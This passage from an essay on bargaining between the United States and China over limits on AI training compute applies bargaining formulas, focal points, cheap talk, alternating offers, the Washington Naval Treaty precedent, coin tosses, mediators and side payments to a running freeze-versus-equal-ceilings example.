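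Both formulas also need figures that the countries may dispute. If the follower believes that a race would be worth only 1 to the leader, it will calculate a Nash solution of 3 each. The leader, which puts the figure at 1.5, will calculate 3.25 for itself and 2.75 for the follower. Although they use the same formula, they are 0.25 apart, which is further than when they disagreed about the formula. The leader would also benefit from exaggerating how much a race is worth to it. If it could persuade the follower that the figure was 2, its payoff would rise to 3.5 under Nash and 3.2 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

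Jesse Clifton's *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* discusses this kind of difficulty for companies whose AI systems will deal with each other after release. The *equilibrium selection problem* is that many combinations of strategies may be stable, including several that satisfy the same standard of fairness, so each system may play its part in a different combination. The *prior selection problem* is that two reasonable parties can start with different priors, or beliefs held before seeing the relevant evidence, about each other's secrets, and may never see enough evidence for those beliefs to converge.

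In Clifton's example, one party says it has committed itself to doing something terrible unless its target pays, and the target has to guess whether this is true. If the party making the threat overestimates how much the target believes it, it may carry out the threat and leave both worse off.

The same thing could happen in compute talks. Suppose the leader says it will never accept anything but a freeze. The follower gets a payoff of 2 if it gives in. If it refuses, it gets 1 if the leader is serious and 4 if the leader is bluffing. The follower should therefore give in only if it thinks the chance that the leader is serious is above two thirds. If the leader believes the follower puts that chance at 80 per cent, the leader may bind itself to the demand. But if the follower actually puts it at 50 per cent, the follower will refuse and the race will continue, even though both had a sensible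 plan.

Clifton suggests that the parties agree in advance on a method for turning shared data into common estimates. Averaging what each side claims to believe would not be enough, because each could gain by misreporting. Governments could adopt a version of this proposal by agreeing how to count chips or test models before they discuss limits. The choice of method would still affect the result. For example, a count of chips alone might make the leader look further ahead than a measure that also included algorithms.

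### When each side's idea of fairness looks like cheating

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested what happens when bargainers use different principles to choose among agreements that would benefit them all, which they call *normative disagreement*. In one of their games, one option pays the players 4 and 1, the other pays them 2 each, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Players can reasonably disagree about what to choose, because the first option has the highest total, the second is better for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them gives the largest product of expected payoffs.

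The researchers trained pairs of computer programs to cooperate, then matched programs that had trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the new pairs usually still cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, cooperation suffered slightly when both programs followed the same standard of fairness and badly when they followed different ones.

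In one game, some programs also mistook a different standard for cheating and retaliated. A compute treaty based on a vague principle might lead governments to do the same. A government that took "equality" to mean equal ceilings might expand its chip stock up to the ceiling in good faith, and a government that took it to mean a freeze would see this as a breach.

Stastny and colleagues then gave the programs a set of acceptable standards, and let them try another when a partner seemed to be following a different one. Cooperation now failed only if the two sets had nothing in common. But a program that would accept two standards ended up following its partner's if the partner would accept only one, so flexibility makes agreement more likely but also lets others take advantage of it. In the compute example, a leader that accepts Kalai-Smorodinsky gives up only 0.16 to protect itself against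 losing 1.59. If the standards were as far apart as the freeze and equal ceilings, each side would have much more reason to insist on its own.

These programs were small, and they knew each other's payoffs, which governments do not. Results from later tests with language models were more mixed. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports that 330 of 1,080 negotiations ended without agreement, and that agents with fairness-oriented goals generally agreed more often than pairs of aggressive ones. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while human players made concessions out of a sense of fairness. Easy agreement can also produce poor deals. In the commercial negotiations of *From Chats to Markets* (2026), the model that did best on efficiency reached the Pareto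 frontier only 21 per cent of the time, and many of its deals were lopsided. These results do not show how governments would behave, but they suggest that stubbornness depends heavily on negotiators' goals.

### Procedures that promise to end the regress

Economists have looked for a procedure to settle disputes between formulas. Van Damme's *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986) describes one in which each party demands what its own formula gives it. If the demands are incompatible, the parties discard every agreement that would give either of them more than it demanded, and apply their formulas to the remaining agreements.

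In the compute example, the leader uses Nash and demands 3.25, while the follower uses Kalai-Smorodinsky and demands 2.91. These add up to more than 6, so they bargain again. The leader's demand doesn't change, because the agreement it wants is still available. The follower can now hope for less than before, so its demand falls to 2.83, then 2.79, and continues towards 2.75. It ends up with the Nash solution, which it could have named at the start. Van Damme shows that, among a broad class of formulas, only Nash is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. Trockel (2002) reaches a similar result in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, using a procedure that allows any formula and any number of parties.

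The follower might well refuse to use such a procedure, however, since it can see what the result would be. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) also points out that van Damme's version does not always produce an efficient agreement, and proposes one that keeps its main conclusion. Other procedures lead to different solutions. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2004), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, study parties that make opening claims and accept a compromise only if they could not do better with an ultimatum. If the parties cannot revise their claims, the result is the Nash solution. If they can revise them freely, it is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the compute example, the choice between these two procedures would be worth 0.16 to each country, and they would want opposite answers, so Torges's regress does arise at this level.

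A mediator might instead appeal to both sides' shared aim of reaching agreement. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018) interpret the Nash solution as the agreement most likely to succeed. If the parties decide independently, the chance that both accept an offer is the product of their individual probabilities of accepting it. The Nash solution maximises this product when each probability rises in proportion to that party's gain. A follower could accept this reasoning without thinking the result especially fair, though it could still dispute the probabilities.

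The regress is harmless if every rule for choosing the rule, and every rule above that, ultimately leads to the same outcome. *Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) describes this idea of Suzuki and Horita's, called *convergence*. In the compute example, it happens when both countries have a no-agreement payoff of 1, because every even-handed formula then gives each of them 3. The choice of procedure matters more when the two countries' positions are further apart.

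### Not knowing who will gain

The argument that choosing the kind of rules first can stall agreement assumes that governments can foresee who will benefit from each kind. If they can't, they have less reason to disagree. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan used the term *veil of uncertainty* for this situation, in which people choose general rules without knowing how the rules will affect them.

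Torges quotes the political scientist Oran Young, who argued in 1989 that treaty negotiators who know the whole Pareto frontier each push for the point on it that suits them best, and may get stuck in tactical bargaining. If they don't know the frontier, they have to explore the options together and are less likely to reach a stalemate, although they may sign an agreement that leaves both sides worse off than necessary. Torges concludes that today's developers may find it easier to agree on common rules than their more far-sighted successors would.

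Uncertainty about which country will lead can reduce or even remove the conflict in the example. Suppose the treaty takes effect in five years, and a freeze would then favour whichever country is ahead. If each country has an even chance of leading by then, a freeze and equal ceilings are both worth 3 to each, so neither country has a reason to prefer either rule. If today's leader has a 60 per cent chance of still leading, a freeze is worth 3.2 to it and equal ceilings 2.8. At 90 per cent, the figures are 3.8 and 2.2, and most of the original conflict remains.

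Compute talks are difficult because governments can already see which country is ahead. They can estimate each other's chips and compare the models their companies release, so they can be almost certain which country would gain from a freeze at present holdings. A later starting date would make the winner less certain, but it would also encourage both countries to buy as many chips as possible before then.

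Uncertainty about the future may still ease disputes over procedures that the parties will use many times. Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, consider a group that must decide how large a majority to require for changes it cannot yet foresee. Under simple assumptions, each member has a favourite majority size and likes other sizes less the further they are from it, which makes compromise easier. Even so, there may be no *self-stable* rule, one that would survive a vote held under that same rule. A compute treaty's procedure for revising its threshold might therefore be easier to agree on than the threshold itself, but it may not stay settled.

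Long-lasting rules should make it harder to predict who will gain, and so make agreement easier. In Fearon's model, however, they make agreement harder, because states will hold out longer for a lasting advantage. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the rule preserves one country's lead. A permanent freeze on chips would preserve it, so the stakes would rise with each year the freeze lasted. A permanent rule requiring both countries to report large training runs could burden either one, depending on which was ahead.

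### Moving first, and talking first

A country can end the regress by moving first. If the leader publicly and irrevocably commits to the Nash solution, the follower's best reply is to accept a payoff of 2.75, since a race would give it only 1. Torges likewise argues that once one AI developer has visibly chosen, the other gains nothing by choosing differently. He thinks this works best when one developer is clearly ahead. In a close race, each may lock in its choice before seeing the other's.

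Moving first is an advantage, so the countries could fight over that too. They would probably fight harder if the first mover were choosing between a freeze and equal ceilings, where moving first is worth 2 points, than between two formulas, where it is worth 0.16. A government might concede 0.16 points to look cooperative. The countries also risk committing to different formulas at the same time, as in the failed threat.

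Talking first is safer than committing first, because a country can still change its mind. It would also remove much of the 50 per cent failure rate, which arises because countries choose without knowing what the others will choose. Clifton hopes that parties with different ideas of fairness would reach some agreement if they could coordinate before the game began. But talking resolves confusion better than conflict, because when the gap between the options is wide, each country can use the conversation to insist on its favourite.

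### Principles that everyone can accept

A government may find it easier to accept a principle, such as "neither side should gain an advantage", than a number, because a minister can accept the principle without having to explain to parliament why the country must switch off half its chips. A principle can also rule out extreme proposals. Stastny and colleagues compare two possible agreements, one giving the players payoffs of 15 and 10 and the other giving them 1 and 11. The second agreement is efficient and the second player prefers it, but nobody applying an impartial standard would choose it.

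The more broadly a principle appeals, the less it is likely to settle. Governments can defend a freeze, halving both stocks or an equal ceiling as equal treatment of the two countries. A freeze allows both the same growth, halving takes the same proportion from each, and an equal ceiling lets both keep the same number. If each government accepts "equality" because it expects its own interpretation to win, they have only postponed the dispute. When it resumes, each may have told its public that the other side has already agreed, which makes it more embarrassing to retreat.

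A more precise principle rules out more options, so it is harder to accept. For example, "Each country should give up the same share of its chips" would rule out both an equal ceiling and a plain freeze, and a government that wanted either would know at once that it had lost. Principles are therefore easier to agree on partly because they are vague, and governments may find a clear principle nearly as hard to agree on as specific numbers.

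### Choosing a forum

The choice of forum determines who has a vote. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that AI will be governed by a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping bodies with none in charge, like the one for climate change. Some of these bodies would include every state, some only a few like-minded governments, and others companies and campaign groups as well.

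Such a system would make the choice of forum less of an obstacle, because states would not have to agree on one forum for everything. They could share scientific findings in a body open to all and discuss security in a smaller group. They could also start with non-binding declarations while a treaty was out of reach. If the forums deal with separate questions, a dispute over one question need not hold up the others.

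The Carnegie Endowment warns of *forum shopping*, in which states take an issue to whichever body suits them or set up a rival one. It considers this especially common between strategic adversaries such as the United States and China, and cites cyberspace as a warning of how far governance can fragment. It therefore approves of Britain's decision to invite China to its AI Safety Summit in 2023. *The Politics of Inevitability* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes how, by July 2026, states without frontier laboratories faced competing offers from the UN, China and an American-led coalition.

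Rival forums are a poorer substitute for agreement on limiting training compute than they are in other areas. Two groups of states could each learn something from their own scientific panel, but if each had its own compute treaty, neither treaty would limit the other group's training, and the race between them would continue. The limit needs at least one forum that includes both the United States and China.

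How hard the countries argue over the forum should depend on how much it affects the result. Suppose that talks in a forum convened by the leader would end in a freeze 80 per cent of the time, and talks at the UN only 20 per cent of the time, with equal ceilings as the alternative in both. The first forum is worth 3.6 to the leader and the second 2.4, a gap of 1.2 points before the countries have begun to negotiate the rules themselves. If the chances were 60 and 40 per cent, the gap would be only 0.4. Direct talks between the two governments are attractive because each can block the other's preferred terms, so the venue gives neither an obvious advantage. However, the states left outside would be asked to accept the result without a vote.

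### When an extra stage is worth having

Whether the stage helps depends mostly on what it leaves undecided and what happens if it fails. In the table, which uses the compute example, both countries choose at the same time and without talking to each other.

| Procedure | Chance of no agreement |
|---|---|
| Choose directly between a freeze and equal ceilings | 67 per cent |
| Choose a formula, which settles the terms; failure ends the talks | 50 per cent |
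| Choose a formula, then settle the figures in a round that fails half the time; any failure ends the talks | 75 per cent |
| Choose a formula, which settles the terms; after a failure, choose directly between a freeze and equal ceilings | 33 per cent |

If the countries still have to agree on the figures after choosing a formula, they would do better to skip the formula unless that later round succeeds at least two times in three. The extra stage can also give legislatures, ministries or allies that must approve the principle a chance to block the treaty before anyone knows what it would contain. Opponents who could not defeat a finished agreement might manage to stop it at this stage. If negotiators can drop a failed discussion of formulas and return to the terms, they may lose only time. But in a race with a 10 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe, a six-month delay would carry about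 a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe.

On this reasoning, the United States and China should not begin by deciding between "a freeze" and "equality". That would amount to choosing between the two sets of terms, and the leader and the follower would see at once what each was worth to them. They would have a better chance of agreeing on questions that do not clearly favour either side, such as how to count chips, how to measure a training run and what evidence would show a breach. The answers would also supply some of the figures that a formula needs, and failing to agree on one question need not stop talks on the limit itself.

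## Picking one agreement: precedents, formulas, first proposals and lotteries

After the United States and China agree on how to count chips, they still have to choose between a freeze and equal ceilings. In the running example, the leader gets 4 from a freeze and 2 from equal ceilings, the follower gets 2 from a freeze and 4 from equal ceilings, and each gets 1 from racing. Negotiators can pick one agreement without changing these payoffs by looking for an option that stands out, letting one side propose, applying a formula, tossing a coin or asking a mediator.

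### Options that stand out

A *focal point* is an option that parties expect each other to choose because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Many chose noon at the clock in Grand Central Station, according to the American Economic Association. The station has no special advantage as a meeting place, but each person expects the other to think of it.

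For training compute, powers of ten stand out. Negotiators who had narrowed a limit to between 8 × 10²³ and 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would probably settle on 10²⁴. For a reporting duty, the thresholds already in law, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, also stand out. But which limits are round numbers depends on the unit. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 hours on an H100 that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, so negotiators who counted in chip-hours would more naturally choose 250,000 or 300,000.

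*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* separates focal points that stand out because of their labels from those that stand out because of their payoffs. A power of ten is the first kind, and an agreement worth 3 to each country would be the second if both countries could calculate that value.

*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested whether labels still help when people prefer different outcomes. People in Chicago chose between the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street, with imaginary payoffs for choosing the same building as a partner. When a match at either building was worth $100 to each person, 90 per cent of 60 people chose the Sears Tower, so two people picked at random would match 82 per cent of the time. In another version, a match at the Sears Tower was worth $100 to one person and $101 to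 the other, and the amounts were reversed for the AT&T Building. Only 60 per cent of 99 people then chose the Sears Tower, which lowers the chance of a match to about 52 per cent.

They repeated the test with real money and two abstract options, X and Y, of which X stands out more. If both players chose Y, they received the same two amounts as if both had chosen X, but swapped between them. Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, later ran the same games with 142 students in Germany, using smaller stakes in the same proportions.

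| Payoffs if both choose X | First players choosing X, 2008 | Second players choosing X, 2008 | Chance of a match, 2008 | Chance of a match, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 76% | 76% | 64% | 93% |
| 5 and 5.10 | 78% | 28% | 38% | 49% |
| 5 and 6 | 33% | 61% | 46% | 49% |
| 5 and 10 | 36% | 60% | 47% | 50% |

When the payoffs differed by ten cents, players in the 2008 experiment matched less often than they would have by tossing coins, because most chose the option that was better for their partner. When the difference was $1 or $5, most chose the option that was better for themselves, which also led to mismatches.

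Crawford and colleagues explain this reversal by assuming that many players guess what an unreflective partner would do and respond to that guess. Suppose the first player thinks there is a 52 per cent chance that the second will choose X, the second's favourite. Choosing X then earns the first player an average of $2.60 (0.52 × $5), while choosing Y earns $2.45 (0.48 × $5.10), so the first player chooses X. If Y pays $6 instead, choosing it earns an average of $2.88, so the first player chooses Y.

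van Elten and Penczynski had each student write a message to a teammate to justify a choice, which let them read the reasoning directly. Among students who thought about what the other side would do, nearly nine in ten mentioned the labels when the payoffs were equal. At most one in ten did so when they were unequal, because most were now thinking about the money. The German students did not repeat the mutual politeness of 2008: even with the smallest difference, a slight majority chose their own favourite.

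These players chose once and could not communicate except through messages between teammates. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* calls the strongest reading of the 2008 result too extreme. Van Elten and Penczynski also mention an earlier experiment in which the layout of the options still affected agreement when interests conflicted. So labels can probably help with details that matter little to either side, such as a starting date or the last digit of a threshold.

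They are much less promising for the main dispute. The better outcome is worth twice as much as the worse one in the most unequal of these games, but three times as much in the freeze example, measured against racing. Both options also stand out, since a government can call a freeze "everyone keeps what they have" and equal ceilings "the same rule for everyone".

### One-way and two-way talk

Governments can talk before they choose, and how they talk makes a large difference. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, let players make non-binding announcements of the action they planned to take. In some games only one player could announce, and in others both announced at the same time, either once or in three rounds.

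Crawford's *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (1998) gives the agreement rates from this experiment and two later ones by the same group.

| Announcements before the choice | Pairs that agreed |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Both players, one round | 55% |
| Both players, three rounds | 63% |
| One player only | 95% |

When only one player could speak, the pair nearly always settled on the speaker's favourite. When both could speak, they often announced conflicting plans.

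Joseph Farrell modelled two-way talk in 1987. In his model, players act on the first pair of announcements that fit together and ignore the rest. If they never get such a pair, they choose at random, as they would have done without talking. In the freeze example, each country would announce its own favourite 90 per cent of the time in a single round, and the chance of agreement would rise from 37.5 per cent to about 49. More rounds would bring it close to 50 per cent but no further, because each country becomes less willing to give way when it knows it can try again. Crawford considers the laboratory results very close to Farrell's predictions.

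One-way talk builds trust less well than two-way talk. In the Stag Hunt, the players want the same outcome but fear being let down. Crawford reports that they reached that outcome 90 per cent of the time when both spoke, 53 per cent when one spoke and almost never when neither did. Compute negotiators might therefore want one side to propose the terms and both sides to declare publicly that they will keep to them.

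However, in a later experiment that Crawford describes, players found a promise to cooperate much less believable when the person making it would gain from the partner's cooperation whether or not that person kept it. A government that secretly planned to race would also want its rival to limit compute, so promises to limit compute would need inspections to back them up.

In *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025) found that one-way talk also led to higher payoffs than two-way talk in a version of the game where each player had private information.

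A party may also signal its intentions by joining the talks. Suppose the leader could get 2.5 by staying out. It would gain nothing by joining unless it expected a freeze, so the follower might infer that it will insist on one. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, gave one player this kind of choice and found only limited support for that reasoning. The outside option changed how people played, but partly because it made one player stand out.

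### First and final offers

A government that hears a proposal can usually answer with its own. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled two parties who take turns making offers until one accepts. In this standard model, states that know each other's payoffs agree at once, on terms the model predicts.

Suppose that the two countries can mix the freeze with equal ceilings, so that their payoffs always add up to 6 and their gains over racing add up to 4. Let δ be the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it comes one round later. A country that proposes keeps a gain of *x* and offers the other just enough to make refusal pointless. By refusing, the other could propose in the next round and gain *x* for itself, which is worth δ*x* today. So:

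*x* + δ*x* = 4, which gives *x* = 4/(1 + δ)

If the discount rate is 0.1 and offers are a year apart, δ is about 0.905 and the proposer gains 2.10. The table adds back the payoff of 1 from racing and compares the total with those under other procedures.

| Procedure | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes the only offer | 4 | 2 |
| Offers alternate once a year, leader first | 3.10 | 2.90 |
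| Offers alternate once a month, leader first | 3.01 | 2.99 |
| The same, but the follower's discount rate is 0.2 | 3.68 | 2.32 |
| Leader offers first; follower makes a final offer a year later | 2.29 | 3.71 |

Making the first proposal helps very little when the other side can reply within a month. Making the final offer helps far more, and so does patience. A government that expected to lose office soon, or that feared the AI race more than the other side did, would get worse terms even if it wrote the first draft.

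It is hard to convince another government that an offer is final, because talks that break off in March can resume in April. An expiring negotiating mandate can make the claim more believable, as it did in the Kennedy Round of trade talks, and so can a legislature that will vote on the text without amending it. If both governments claim to have made their final offer, the outcome again depends on which can hold out longer.

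The other side may also refuse out of a sense of fairness. If the leader offered only a freeze, the follower would get 1 of the 4 points of joint gain, or 25 per cent. Torges cites experiments in which one person proposes how to split a sum and both get nothing if the other refuses. Western university students usually offered between 42 and 48 per cent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. A review Torges cites found that cultures differ systematically in how people respond to offers, but not in what they offer. A proposer could therefore easily misjudge what a foreign government would refuse. Governments bargain over much larger stakes than these players did, but their publics may punish them for accepting a humiliating deal.

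No rule settles who would make the first proposal on compute. The United States could propose a detailed plan with some authority, because it has the most chips to give up. China could present its own draft at the United Nations, where it might find more support among states that lack frontier firms. Either might start from a text that outsiders have written, such as the MIRI draft, since definitions and inspection rules take a long time to prepare. Once the United States and China had signed, most other states could only join on those terms or stay out.

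### Formulas for dividing compute

A proposal is harder to dismiss as mere self-interest when its numbers come from a formula. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions divide payoffs, which nobody can observe, but negotiators more often divide something they can count. Suppose, as before, that the United States has 10 units of chips and China has 1, and that they agree on a joint cap of 10 units. China has roughly four times as many people as the United States.

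| Formula | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing chips | 9.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of the existing-chip and equal shares | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 |
| In proportion to population | 2 | 8 |

A formula needs a unit, a reference date and figures that both sides accept, and each of these affects the result. If the reference date is in the future, both countries have a reason to buy chips before it arrives. If it is in the past, the country that has grown faster since then will object. Population figures are harder to manipulate, but a formula based on population would make the United States give up four fifths of its chips and allow China far more than it has.

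The available data can influence which formulas the parties consider. Crawford describes experiments by Alvin Roth in which people bargained freely. Their discussions tended to focus on one or two standards of fairness that they could apply with the information everyone had. If inspectors publish chip counts but nobody publishes reliable figures on algorithms or military need, negotiators will probably argue about shares of chips. A leader should therefore care which statistics an early agreement makes public.

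### The Washington Naval Treaty

The best historical test of a formula based on existing stocks is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain and Japan were in an expensive race to build battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington with a complete plan. According to EBSCO, it gave the United States and Britain about 500,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) each, and Japan 300,000. In his speech, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), Hughes also proposed that nobody build a capital ship for at least ten years.

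Hughes made existing strength the base because he saw no other place to stop. He argued that every nation was equally free to compete and could find reasons to do so. If one government obtained a larger share by pleading special needs, the others could plead theirs. A few days later he telegraphed his ambassador in Tokyo that the alternatives were competition or "stopping where we are" (U.S. Department of State, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*). Existing strength was also a practical base because naval experts on all sides could count ships and estimate their tonnage.

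The count still required judgement. Hughes included ships under construction according to how complete they were. He told the ambassador that, on that basis, Japan's fleet was closer to 50 per cent of the American one than to 60, and that the United States had offered 60 to be generous. Japan could have calculated a different "existing strength" by counting only finished ships or by starting from its own building plans.

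Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, accepted the plan in principle but asked for slightly more than 60 per cent because of Japan's geographical position. Japan's naval planners wanted at least 70, because a fleet that crossed the Pacific to attack Japan would need a large margin over the defenders, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. American naval officers made much the same assessment, so their delegation insisted on 60, according to 1914-1918-online.

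Kato gave way over the protests of Japanese officers at the conference. He thought Japan needed good relations with the United States and could not afford the race. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, another reason was that the treaty would shrink the American fleet and so make it less dangerous to Japan. Kato also obtained a ban on new fortifications on some Pacific islands. The ban made the 60 per cent ratio more valuable to Japan, so the formula did not settle the dispute by itself.

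The negotiators protected the 5:5:3 ratio between Britain, the United States and Japan more carefully than the totals. Japan wanted to keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship, and the Americans consented in December, according to a press cable held by the National Library of New Zealand. Britain and the United States would then need to build ships of equal power, according to a report in Papers Past. The final limits were 525,000 tons for each of them and 315,000 for Japan, which kept the ratio but put all three totals about 5 per cent above Hughes's round figures.

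Hughes did not use existing strength as the standard for France and Italy, because the First World War had distorted the size of their fleets. Italy wanted a navy as large as France's, and each received 175,000 tons. The parties thus used a different standard within the same treaty where the first did not suit them.

The ratio lasted about fourteen years. It covered only capital ships and aircraft carriers, so the navies competed in cruisers until another treaty limited those too in 1930. Many Japanese officers had never accepted an inferior ratio, and by the mid-1930s their government was demanding equality. The United States and Britain refused. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the original treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

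Existing stocks thus gave the powers a ratio to agree on, but only for as long as the weaker party preferred that ratio to a race. In 1921 Japan faced a much richer rival that could easily outbuild it, so the ratio may have reflected bargaining power as much as respect for a formula. A Chinese government that expected to catch up in chips would have less reason to accept a ratio based on existing stocks. China would also start further behind than Japan did. Hughes raised Japan's share relative to the United States from about 50 per cent to 60, an increase of a fifth. The same proportional increase would take China from 1 unit of chips to 1.2, against 10 for the United States.

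### Coin tosses

If neither side will accept the other's favourite, they could toss a coin to choose between a freeze and equal ceilings. Each country then has an even chance of getting 4 or 2, an average of 3. When each chooses at random on its own, the average is only 1.75. At a discount rate of 0.1, the coin toss is worth 30 in total to each country, while waiting for the other to concede is worth 20.

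A shared signal like this can produce a *correlated equilibrium*, an idea the mathematician Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. Each party hears a recommendation and does best by following it, provided the others follow theirs. If the coin comes up heads and the follower expects the leader to choose the freeze, the follower gets 2 by choosing it too and 1 by insisting on equal ceilings, so no court has to enforce this choice.

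The parties can use a weighted coin. If the leader's no-agreement payoff were 1.5, a 62.5 per cent chance of a freeze would give the leader 3.25 and the follower 2.75, the same as the Nash solution. But the parties can then argue about the odds as they argued about the formulas.

Two rivals can toss a coin without trusting each other or anyone else. Each picks a secret number and sends the other a coded version that fixes the choice without revealing it. They then disclose both numbers and add them. If the sum is even, they adopt a freeze; if it is odd, they adopt equal ceilings. Neither can steer the result by choosing its number, but whoever discloses last can work out the result first and quit if it has lost.

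The main problem with any lottery between states is that the loser can walk away. It faces the same choice as before the toss, and can still refuse and hope that the winner will give in. Correlated equilibrium assumes that each side expects the other to follow the result, which is hard to believe when a government has just lost something important by chance. A minister could defend a concession to parliament by saying that it was fair or that the country got something in return, but losing a toss is a much weaker defence, especially if the result is permanent.

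States do accept drawing lots for smaller matters. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on settling disputes peacefully, governments that could not agree on an umpire for an arbitration were to draw lots among candidates as a last resort. They knew the candidates were qualified, and the choice applied to only one case. A compute treaty could use lots to choose which data centres to inspect first or which of two laboratories would test a model.

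### Taking turns

The countries could alternate, applying a freeze one year and equal ceilings the next, so that each gets its preferred rule some of the time. At a discount rate of 0.1, the country that went first would average 3.05 and the other 2.95. With five-year turns the gap would widen to about 3.24 and 2.76, because the second country would wait longer for its preferred rule. Short turns are therefore fairer. They would also make a coin toss to decide who goes first easier to accept than one that settled the whole treaty.

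Rotation works poorly for chip limits. A follower that had built up to an equal ceiling would not willingly destroy those chips when the freeze returned, and a leader that had benefited from a five-year freeze might leave the treaty before the equal ceiling took effect. Both countries would also have to believe that the treaty would last until the next turn. Rotation works better for posts and procedures, which are also among the hardest things for governments to split. The two countries could take turns chairing the treaty's council, appointing its chief inspector or setting its agenda.

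### Human mediators

A mediator can choose one agreement, as a coin toss would, but can also give reasons for the choice. In some games, a mediator who gives each side a private recommendation can achieve results that no public coin toss can match. Even a simple public suggestion can have a large effect. Crawford describes an experiment by John Van Huyck, Ann Gillette and Raymond Battalio in which players could not talk but heard a suggestion that they were free to ignore. When several outcomes were equally good and the suggestion named one, 98 per cent of players coordinated, against 40 per cent without a suggestion. When the suggestion named an unfair outcome, only 16 per cent coordinated.

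A mediator who recommended a freeze to the United States and China would be in the second position. Recommending a mixture worth 3 to each would have a better chance, if the governments accepted that the payoffs were equal. They would have to trust the mediator to be neutral and competent, and to keep what they said confidential, since each would be reluctant to say how badly it needed a deal if the other might find out. A small state with no frontier firms might seem neutral on chips but still depend on one of the two for trade or defence.

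### AI mediators

Some writers on AI propose a mediator that would keep no memory of failed talks. It would be a program built around a language model, running inside a secure processor that even the computer's owner could not look into. Both governments would inspect the program, and each would send it their real limits in encrypted form. If the program found terms that satisfied both, it would disclose them. Otherwise it would delete everything and report only that no deal was possible.

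To trust such a program, the governments would have to believe that the processor had no hidden access and that the model did not favour one side. The first would be hard to accept because the best-known secure processors come from American and British designers. To guard against a biased model, the governments could run several and require matching results, but models trained on similar data might share a bias. The proposal is still only a sketch and has not been tested.

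Even a perfect mediator could not make honesty the best strategy. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have a secret price, no procedure can in general guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Governments would have similar reasons to exaggerate. In the running example, if each country told the program that racing was worth 3.1 to it, the claims would total 6.2. An agreement can provide at most 6 in total, so the program would report that no deal was possible, although both countries would gladly have accepted 3 each.

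People are often more honest than the theory assumes. Crawford reports an experiment by Kathleen Valley and colleagues in which buyers and sellers who could communicate, even if only in writing, often revealed enough to beat the theoretical limit. Players in Cabrales and colleagues' experiment told the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Governments may be less candid, since they have officials whose job is to work out what their government would gain from a false figure.

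## Changing what each side gains: payments, technology sharing and linked issues

The procedures described so far choose between a freeze and equal ceilings without changing what either is worth to the parties. In a *side payment*, one party gives the other something in return for accepting terms the recipient likes less, which changes what those terms are worth to both. In the running example, a freeze gives the leader 4 a year and the follower 2. If the leader hands over something worth 1 a year, each gets 3. A fair coin toss between the freeze and equal ceilings also gives each an average of 3, but the government that loses the toss has to explain the loss.

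A payment can also let the countries choose whichever rule is worth more in total. Suppose a freeze were cheaper to inspect, giving the leader 5 and the follower 2, while equal ceilings still gave the leader 2 and the follower 4. If they chose the freeze and the leader paid the follower 1.5, each country would gain 3.5. A coin toss between the two rules would also give the leader 3.5 on average, but would give the follower only 3.

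Even a payment too small to settle the dispute can shorten it. If each country offers to pay the other 0.5 in return for its favourite rule, getting that rule is worth 3.5 to a country and accepting the other's is worth 2.5. In Fearon's war of attrition, at a discount rate of 0.1, this reduces the average delay from 10 years to 3.3.

### What a payment requires

The two countries need something they can divide, such as money, chips or access to AI models. A veto does not qualify because it can't be divided. The recipient must also value the payment at close to what it costs the giver. If the follower values it at only half its cost, a payment that costs the leader 1 leaves the leader with 3 and the follower with 2.5. The best payments are things the follower values more than the leader does, such as software that costs little to copy.

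The follower must also believe that the leader will keep paying. At a discount rate of 0.1, a payment of 1 a year is worth 10 if it lasts forever and 2.6 if it stops after three years. The leader may be tempted to stop, because even without the payment, the follower would get 2 from the freeze and only 1 from racing. Paying everything at the start moves the risk to the leader. If China would rather race than accept a lasting freeze, as Salib and Goldstein expect, it could take the money and go back to racing.

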